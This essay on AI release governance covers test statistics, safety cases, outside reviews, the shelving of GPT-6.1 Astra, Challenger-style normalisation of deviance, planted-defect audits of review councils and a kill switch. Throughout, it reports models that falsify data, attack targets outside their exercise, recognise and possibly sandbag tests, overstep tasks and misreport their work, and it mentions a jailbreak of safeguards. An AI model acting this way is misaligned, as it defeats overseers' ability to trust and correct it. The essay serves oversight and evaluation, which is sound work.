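The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out the higher one. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would have to test the model on three days' worth of traffic before launch and find no failures.

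A council could tolerate a bound of 1,000 clumsy summaries a day, but the same bound would be alarming for usable help with a biological weapon, so it makes little sense to require the same number of tests for every kind of failure.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent. If engineers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, they have closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the bound is nearly 10%. Tools that rewind a conversation and try another approach also make tests less independent, because the branches share a beginning. A grader that misses failures raises the bound too. If it detects only half of them, 3,000 clean results are equivalent to 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

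### When the tests differ from real use

The bound applies to conversations drawn from the same mix as the tests. If users' conversations differ from that mix, the bound can be wrong by any amount, and running more of the same tests won't help.

In Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, or 0.17%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified none. A council that saw only those 20,000 runs would correctly calculate an upper bound of 0.015%, but the rate without the explanation was more than eleven times that.

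The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found that a small change in instructions made a large difference. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, the model attacked simulated suppliers of open-source software, which were outside the exercise, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A council would therefore need to know which instructions are more like those of real customers.

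Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When they do, good behaviour in the test can't show that they will behave as well afterwards. Apollo found that Astra stated in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting Apollo reported and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

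A bad result can also be hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated, so it may have attacked targets it believed were fake. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

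OpenAI tried to measure how much models' recognising a test affected the results of its Codex simulation. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. After removing every task in which either Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer severe flags for Astra than for Sol. Councils should routinely ask for this check, but it misses any suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's documentation as quoted by thezvi.

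Developers use models to build their tests, which is part of the difficulty. In the Codex simulation, a language model produced the responses of the software tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged how realistic the results were. When it compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time (random guessing would give 50%). AISI also had language models simulate every tool. Simulation makes it affordable to run tens of thousands of tests, but simulated surroundings contain mistakes, and Astra correctly identified some of them.

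OpenAI's training guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which work must stop. A release council could set such a level for each test suite and, if a model exceeds it, treat a good score as no evidence. It can also compare predictions with behaviour during a staged rollout to real users. This helps with common faults but comes too late for faults that even the first users must not encounter.

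### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

A safety case is supposed to supply the argument that a model is safe enough, which test results alone do not provide. The argument must be defensible and tied to a given context, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it, and counts giving a model to the developer's own staff as a kind of deployment.

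An invented example shows the form of this argument, which OpenAI did not make. The example uses figures from OpenAI's Codex simulation, except for the 90%, which is made up.

```
claim:       employees can let this model work on company code without
             serious unauthorised actions that go unnoticed
argument 1:  it rarely attempts them (34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks)
argument 2:  a monitor catches 90% of the attempts
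argument 3:  backups let the company undo most of the rest
assumption:  real tasks resemble the simulated ones
```

A reviewer can attack it in five steps.

1. **Pin down the claim.** "Company code" might or might not include the programs that handle customers' data. If the model will also read Slack, the case has to cover that, because an argument for one context says little about another.
2. **Find out where each number came from.** The 34 flags came from a monitor, so they leave out every attempt that the monitor missed. If the same monitor appears in argument 2, the case relies on it twice.
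3. **Look for a single event that defeats several protections.** A model that obtains an administrator's credentials might be able to switch off the monitor and delete the backups.
4. **Try to build a counterexample.** The council gives a colleague who did not write the case a week and access to the model, and asks for one realistic task in which the claim fails.
5. **Ask what would make the authors withdraw it.** If they can't name a result that would change their minds, the tests were not really supporting the claim.

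At 100,000 tasks a day, the simulated rate would produce about 63 flags, assuming each flag is correct. If the monitor catches 90% of attempts, there are about 70 attempts, and 7 go unnoticed. If it catches only half, there are about 126, and 63 go unnoticed. The flag count is the same in both cases, so the council can't use it to work out how many attempts the monitor misses. The council needs a separate measurement of the monitor's catch rate, for instance by planting known violations among ordinary tasks. This is especially important for Astra, because OpenAI found that its written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

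A reviewer who attacks a claim usually shows that the evidence supports a smaller one, such as that the model can be allowed to work on code that has no connection to live systems. The council can approve the smaller claim and ask for more evidence on the rest.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new abilities at each level make these cases hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews.

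Those guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group on releases, so a single safety manager would formally have more power over a training run than the whole group has over a release.

### What outside reviewers get to see

Outside reviewers can try things that the developer's staff did not think of, and they have less reason to want the launch. How much they can conclude depends on what the developer gives them and how long they have it.

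| Reviewer and model | What the reviewer worked with | Result | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | False labels in 0.17% of ordinary runs | Whether the low rate reflected the model's recognition of tests |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated networks, tools and targets | Attacks on outside suppliers in 12% of runs under one set of rules | Whether the model would attack real targets |
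| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads | An estimated 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | How the model would resist new kinds of attack |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert attempts to defeat the safeguards | A universal jailbreak | Whether the safeguards at launch stopped it |

The last row comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that configuration. The public therefore had an independent finding that the safeguards had failed, but only assurances from OpenAI and testers it had engaged that the fix worked. A council inside the company could have secured an independent check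 of the fix by delaying the launch until AISI had retested the safeguards.

Apollo had only three days, but that was enough for at least 30,000 runs of a single task, so it evidently didn't lack computing capacity. Reviewers also need time to read results, notice that a test was misleading and design a better one, which takes about as long as it did before models became fast. Apollo also lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra recognized tests with how often GPT-5.5 did.

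A council that hires more outside reviewers may still get conflicting results. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little change in dangerous biological abilities, according to thezvi, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. thezvi suspects that the model deliberately underperformed because it detected that it was being tested, which is possible but unproven. When results for a dangerous ability conflict, the highest credible score is the most informative, because a model can score below its real ability for many reasons but can't easily score above it, so the council should not average the results.

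Before a council counts an outside review as evidence, it should know whether the reviewers had the final version of the model, could test it with the safeguards both on and off, saw its reasoning, and had time for a second round. If most of these conditions were not met, the review may still have found something important, but it is very weak evidence that the model has no other faults.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

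On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. The model was due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI had designed it to handle complicated tasks with less help from people, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

Internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations,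 as relayed by Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The Journal did not name the evaluations.

The model had improved in one way: it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be related to the failures, as Jain's remarks about a trade-off imply, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will sometimes ignore a limit it should have respected.

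It is much less clear who decided. Jain explained the decision publicly, and the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, but neither fact identifies who made the decision or shows whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or the board's safety committee took part. Jackson calls the company's decision "seemingly unilateral", praises it, and argues that no private company should be making it. He points out that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference. Competitors under the same pressure might decide differently. A government reviewer would remove that conflict of interest, but with the access AISI had to GPT-5.5, it could not have judged the final safeguards any better than AISI did.

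OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings that had stopped the release. By early November, its *Safety* page listed two other models with the 6.1 number, Sol and Terra. On 18 November, OpenAI described holding back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra as taking more time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a postponement than what the press reported. It isn't clear whether employees kept using the shelved model.

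GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a council would want both models' scores on the same test, along with the threshold and its date. The newer model's fault may have been much milder, but without the older model's scores, an outsider can't tell whether the model improved or the standard fell.

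The public evidence suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on safety tests and OpenAI respected the result. Nobody has reported that the model passed its required tests, so there is no evidence that anyone vetoed a model that had passed. An automated gate could have made the same decision if OpenAI had set numerical thresholds in advance, so the case doesn't prove that human judgement works as a last check.

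People may still have mattered. If there was no fixed threshold, someone had to weigh the overreach against the gain in persistence, and Jain's talk of a trade-off suggests that this happened. If there was one, someone had to resist waiving it just before a large public event, with a better product ready to ship. Respecting a failed test under those conditions matters a good deal, but it is easier than refusing the GPT-4o update would have been. The GPT-6.1 case therefore can't show that OpenAI would now act on its testers' unease alone.

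### Approving with conditions

A council can approve a release with restrictions. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group of approved testers access to the full cyber abilities. The company also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

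In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations for defensive security work and did not offer it to the general public.

Restricting a feature lets millions of people use the rest of the model, but it depends on refusals and filters that any of them can attack, and experts defeated GPT-5.5's in six hours. Restricting the recipients prevents outsiders from trying jailbreaks on the model. The developer then depends on its partners to protect their accounts, and it learns less about ordinary use because there is so little of it. Starting with few recipients seems safer for an ability that could do irreversible harm. OpenAI later narrowed access in a similar way, planning to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group.

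Conditions work best against misuse of a particular ability. They would have been harder to write for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults could appear in any long task. OpenAI could have required the model to ask users before taking consequential actions. In tests of realistic office work, giving GPT-5.6 Sol such a policy cut the share of tasks with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. But a user who approves an action relies on the model's account of it, and inaccurate accounts were one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults.

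A condition also needs an owner and an end date, or the launch team will remember the approval and forget the rest. For a model with strong cyber abilities, the council might write:

```
condition:    full cyber abilities only for organisations on the approved list
enforced by:  account checks and request filters
tested:       outside experts attack both before launch
evidence:     weekly list of accounts with access, and of blocked requests
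owner:        the head of security
expires:      after 60 days, unless the council renews it
if it fails:  access closes the same day, and the council meets
```

The council should see the results of the outside attack before it approves anything. Until then the restriction is only a plan, and the council would in effect be approving the unrestricted model.

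## How approval becomes a formality, and how to detect it

A release council can have the power to refuse, a complete file and enough time to read it, and still approve everything. Usually nobody intends this. The members get used to seeing sound candidates, and they learn about each one from people who want to launch it. An observer who sees only the decisions can't easily tell such a council from a careful one that rarely finds a fault.

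### Trusting the automated result

A council usually meets after the candidate has passed the automated gates. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. Such a council mostly risks overlooking problems that the gates didn't flag.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and beside each one they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced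 were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong with the image in front of them. A council member who reads only a summary of test results has no underlying evidence to check it against, and may do worse. But the radiologists worked alone, while a council has hours for each candidate and can request more evidence, so the percentages don't apply to a council.

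A member can use the candidate model and write down an impression before opening the test results, so that the results can't shape it. This probably helps keep approval from becoming a formality.

### Missing faults because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In laboratory experiments published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target object. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

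Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Spreading them out kept cancers to about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw, and none of them reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

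| | Misses when half the cases had the target | Misses when about 1% had it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory picture searches | 7% | 30% |
| Breast screening by experts | 12% | 30% |

The 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were visible. In the later session, all six radiologists found 7 of them, and at least one radiologist found each of the other 8. The setting had changed along with the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues think lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did worse when they believed they were examining real patients.

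People miss rare faults partly because, when they expect to find nothing, they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they call an unclear case a fault, according to research reviewed in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute these misses mainly to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

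A council's expectations are likely to be affected in a similar way, even though it doesn't search pictures and spends far longer on each candidate than the two minutes or so that each mammogram got in the three-hour session. A member who has approved 50 sound candidates in a row has good reason to think the next one is sound, so they will ask fewer questions and want more proof before objecting. This makes it easy to dismiss a vague doubt, like the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

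The obvious remedies may not work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including having two people search together and making people slow down. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

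A second reader may help if the two readers work separately. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random. If two people each miss 30% of such faults at random, only 9% of the faults will be missed by both. But people tended to miss the same harder targets repeatedly. A second council member reading the same file alone is therefore good protection against carelessness, but to catch a subtle fault, the council needs somebody with different knowledge or a different way of testing.

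### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, examined both how the joint failed and how NASA came to approve the launch.

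On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past the first of the two rings in the joint.

That evening the engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers. Roger Boisjoly and others explained that cold, hard rubber would take longer to seal the joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

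George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the answer, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He later testified that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He thought the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

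Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without the engineers.

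When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at NASA, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody replied. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA shortly before midnight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, was still arguing for a delay, and NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

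Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. Boisjoly could not quantify how much the cold would raise the risk, because nobody had enough data on cold joints.

Once the burden of proof had reversed, missing data became a reason to launch, though it would normally have been a reason to wait. Lund said he did not notice the reversal until several days later.

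A council's approval can also become a formality. If the chair asks "Does anyone object?", each doubter has to make a case on the spot, and silence counts as approval. The chair could instead ask what evidence shows that this candidate is ready for this use. An objector then only has to point to a missing test to hold the release until someone supplies it.

The launch date made the burden heavier. Thiokol's engineers had known about the joint's weakness for at least a year. If they had agreed on a temperature limit with NASA during the summer, waiting for a warmer day would have been routine. When they proposed the limit the night before the launch, it looked like an attack on the schedule. A council will find it much easier to refuse a release if it agrees on its grounds for refusal before the marketing staff choose a date.

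The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". An AI developer's safety staff could face similar pressure, because they may depend on the head of a product for computing power, promotion or their next project.

### Who writes the file, and who signs it

The formal review of Challenger's readiness followed the prescribed steps. Contractors certified their parts in writing, NASA's project managers endorsed the certificates, and the approvals went up through two more levels of management. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paperwork. The managers who prepared the booster's part of the file were the ones who had decided that the problem was tolerable.

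Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. William Lucas, who headed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, had heard in the morning that some Thiokol staff had been worried about the cold. He did not pass this on, partly because he had seen a document Kilminster had signed.

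With so many signatures, each manager could rely on the manager below. Mulloy considered the matter closed at his level, Reinartz decided not to take it higher, and Lucas was outside the formal chain. A long chain weakens a warning even if everyone in it is fairly conscientious. If each of four managers passes on a serious doubt 80% of the time, the doubt reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

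More signatures would have made the approval even more of a formality. It works better to have the person with the strongest objection write one page directly to the council, which reads it unedited and questions the author. Each signature should also state what the signer personally checked, because "approved" could mean almost anything. Somebody can later test a specific claim such as "I read the 34 severe cases."

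### Exceptions that become the norm

In December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after another damaged seal, it imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped later flights until somebody resolved the problem. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight, and the officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

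Each time the space shuttle returned safely, the next waiver became easier to grant. Hackaday's *books you should read feynmans appendix to the challenger disaster report* (2017) summarises the reasoning that because NASA had flown with this risk before and nothing had happened, it was safe to do so again. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches.

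The 24 earlier successful flights were very weak evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% (0.99 to the power of 24) if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. Vaughan's account emphasizes this shift more than managers knowingly taking risks, which matters because people don't report a problem they no longer see. The commission found that the booster managers did not appear to think the damage was critical, and one official later discovered that they had stopped recording it as an anomaly.

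Boisjoly still saw the danger. In an earlier memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he had warned that without a dedicated team to fix the joint, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

An AI developer creates similar exceptions when it releases a model that narrowly failed a test and then uses that model's score as the baseline for the next model. A fixed minimum score doesn't help if people keep waiving it, so every later file should include the number of past waivers. The council can also require a higher authority to approve a third waiver, because by then the launch team is in effect asking for a new rule.

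### The record at AI developers

The public evidence on AI developers is thinner, and much of it comes from unnamed employees. The clearest case of a release without review is Microsoft's 2022 test of a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a June 2024 New York Times report that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board approved it afterward.

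The missing review is therefore documented. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test, but that claim still rests on his account. A board asked to approve a test that has begun has to find a reason to stop something people are already using, much as Thiokol's engineers had to find a reason to stop a countdown.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the main example of a launch date set before the review. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the week had been long enough to complete the tests but that the timing was squeezed.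 A team can run every test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, that the description was not very fair and that the company's practices remained "really rigorous". Faster software may explain part of the reduction. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Outsiders can't check that classification without the report.

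Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, carried by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

His refusal isn't evidence that the committee is passive, since a company might reasonably keep the details of an unsafe model secret, and members may speak more freely in private. But OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions each year without revealing anything about a particular model. In the same article, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the committee's powers could prove important or could be "just the words on paper", and that nobody outside yet knew which.

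The most disputed case concerns the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The reported reason was a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* adds that the team's biology and cybersecurity specialists joined existing teams and its head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

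OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) updated *OpenAI preparedness team* to record the dispute.

The two accounts agree that specialists work in separate areas, but disagree on whether a central team still exists. The arrangement may be older than the report, since a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread over multiple teams, with all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Such an arrangement can leave nobody whose main job is to combine the separate findings and argue against a release.

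The team's frequent changes of leadership are better documented. OpenAI reassigned its head in July 2024, his successor moved to other work in early 2025, and Scandinaro had arrived only in February 2026. A new head may not know which exceptions a predecessor accepted, or why. Still, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the month after the reported disbandment, so evidently its staff could find serious faults after the reorganisation and its leaders would act on them.

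### What a record without vetoes shows

Outsiders often ask whether a council has ever refused a release. The answer tells them less than they might expect. Suppose that 5% of submissions are unfit, that a council reviews 40 of them, and that it never refuses a sound one. If it catches every unfit submission, the chance that it issues no veto at all is:

```
perfect council:            0.95^40                ≈ 13%
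council that catches half:  (1 - 0.05 × 0.5)^40    ≈ 36%
```

The perfect council has a clean record about one time in eight, because no unfit candidate happened to arrive. The council that misses half of the unfit candidates has a clean record more than a third of the time. The third column of the table gives the result of a better test, which the next part explains.

| Share of unfit submissions caught | No veto in 40 submissions | All five planted defects missed |
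|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 36% | 3% |
| 10% | 82% | 59% |

A clean record is still slight evidence of a weak council, since a council that catches 10% is about four times as likely to have one as a council that catches 80%. A clean record over 200 submissions would be stronger evidence, because a perfect council would have almost no chance of one, while a council that catches 10% would have a 37% chance.

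This reasoning depends on knowing what share of submissions is unfit, and usually nobody knows that. If the share is 1% instead of 5%, even a perfect council has a 67% chance of issuing no vetoes in 40 submissions. If Kolter had said that his committee had never halted a release, that answer alone would not have shown whether the committee was lax or OpenAI's models had been fit to release.

The council may also prevent bad submissions. Engineers who expect hard questions will fix a candidate first or never submit it, so a strict council can veto fewer candidates than a lenient one. A record of withdrawn candidates would show this effect if it gave the reason for each withdrawal.

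Frequent vetoes would not prove that a council reviews submissions carefully either. A nervous council could refuse one submission in five at random and still approve most of the unfit ones.

### Planting defective files

A more direct test is to give the council files with known defects and count how many it catches. This test doesn't depend on how common real faults are. As the table shows, a council that catches 80% of defects will almost never miss all five planted ones, while one that catches 10% will miss all five more often than not.

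Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use their method as a routine quality check. They had to invent patient names and numbers, supply a plausible history for each case, and keep the inserted cases out of the official records. A developer similarly needs to keep planted files from being released. One person outside the council and the launch team should hold the list of planted files, and the release software should block any candidate on it, even if the council approves it.

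Different defects test different skills, so the planted files should vary:

| Planted defect | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The main safety test ran on an earlier version | Compare the identifiers in the test logs |
| A threshold became easier after the results came in | Read the threshold's history |
| The summary leaves out a tester's objection | Talk to the testers |
| The model flatters users although every score is good | Use the model |

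A council might always find the first two and never find the last. Its average would look respectable, but the council would still have approved the GPT-4o update.

Five files are enough to identify a council that catches almost nothing, but too few to measure a competent council's catch rate precisely. If a council finds four of the five, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If it finds 16 of 20 over four years, the range narrows to between 56% and 94%, assuming its members and their habits have stayed much the same.

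The developer should plant files without defects as well as defective ones, because a council that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Reviewing five of each a year, at three hours per file, would take 30 hours, which is 5% of the time of a council that meets 12 hours a week for 50 weeks.

Planting files may also improve the reviews. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies planted targets as a remedy of this kind. If 2 of 100 real submissions are faulty, adding these ten files raises the faulty share from 2% to about 6%. Evans and colleagues avoided making cancers much more common because they wanted to observe normal practice, but a council would want reviewers to see faults more often. Laboratory work on bursts of frequent targets suggests that the council should learn the right answer soon after each decision. It should also expect more false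 alarms.

The method is hardest to use for flagship models, where it matters most, because everybody at a frontier developer knows which one is coming and nobody can invent another. The key holder can instead alter a copy of the real file, for example by swapping in the log of an older test, and reveal the change after the council has recorded its view but before anybody acts on it. The council then has to meet again with the correct file, which is worth the extra time for a model with dangerous abilities.

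Members should know that planted files exist, but not when to expect them. If managers use the results to punish individuals, members will protect themselves by objecting to everything, and the number of planted files they catch will be a poor measure of how carefully they review.

### Other signs of a real review

A developer can also look at how the council handles ordinary submissions. These signs are easy to collect and to fake, so the developer needs to check whether each one changed anything.

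| Sign | Suggests a real review if | Can mislead if |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions imposed | They changed what users received, and somebody enforced them | The launch team had already planned them |
| Questions asked | An answer led to a new test or a repair | Members ask easy ones to fill the minutes |
| Time spent | Difficult candidates take longer than simple ones | A presentation by the launch team uses most of it |
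| Recorded dissent | The minutes give the objection and the council's answer | Members settle real disagreements before the meeting |

Review time is especially worth tracking because people who expect to find nothing tend to stop early. It should include only the hours members spend reading, testing and asking questions. If the council's reviews of similar candidates shrink from three hours to one over a year, the council may have become more efficient or may have stopped looking, and planted files can show which.

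Dissent is useful even when the council overrules it. If every decision for two years has been unanimous, either the candidates were all easy or people have stopped saying what they think. An interviewer from outside the launch team can ask members and testers privately which release worried them most, then check whether the minutes mention that worry. Minutes of the final call before the Challenger launch would have shown no disagreement at the end, although several engineers strongly opposed the launch.

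Comparing decisions with planned launch dates also helps. If 50 reviews in a row finish in time for the announced date, the council has probably been fitting its work to the schedule, because serious reviews sometimes need another week.

When a released model turns out to be faulty, the developer should ask whether the file the council reviewed contained a warning. Hindsight makes this hard to judge. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rereading an old mammogram knows that cancer appeared later. A developer can avoid this problem by mixing the old file with several from sound releases and giving them all to reviewers who don't know any of the outcomes. If most reviewers find the warning, the original council should have found it too.

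## How a kill switch stops a model, and what it leaves running

Even a careful release council will approve some faulty models, and a model in training can do damage before any council sees it. Someone then needs a kill switch to stop the running model. The switch has to work without relying on the program that uses the model, because closing that program is not always enough. The program may have a bug, belong to another team or be open to tampering by the model.

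Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, is probably the best-documented kill switch at a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system for tracking and stopping the company's research workloads. The system covers *inference* (running a model to produce output) wherever OpenAI's researchers use it, including in training, evaluation and data processing.

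### From registration to refusal

Control Room connects three things. The job is a program that researchers write and run, such as a training experiment. The inference engine runs the model on specialised chips and returns its output to the job. The central service keeps a record of every job and whether it may continue. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job.
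2. The job registers with Control Room. If a model will act as an agent, the registration has to link the job to an approved safety case.
3. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
4. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the engine a request with this identifier.
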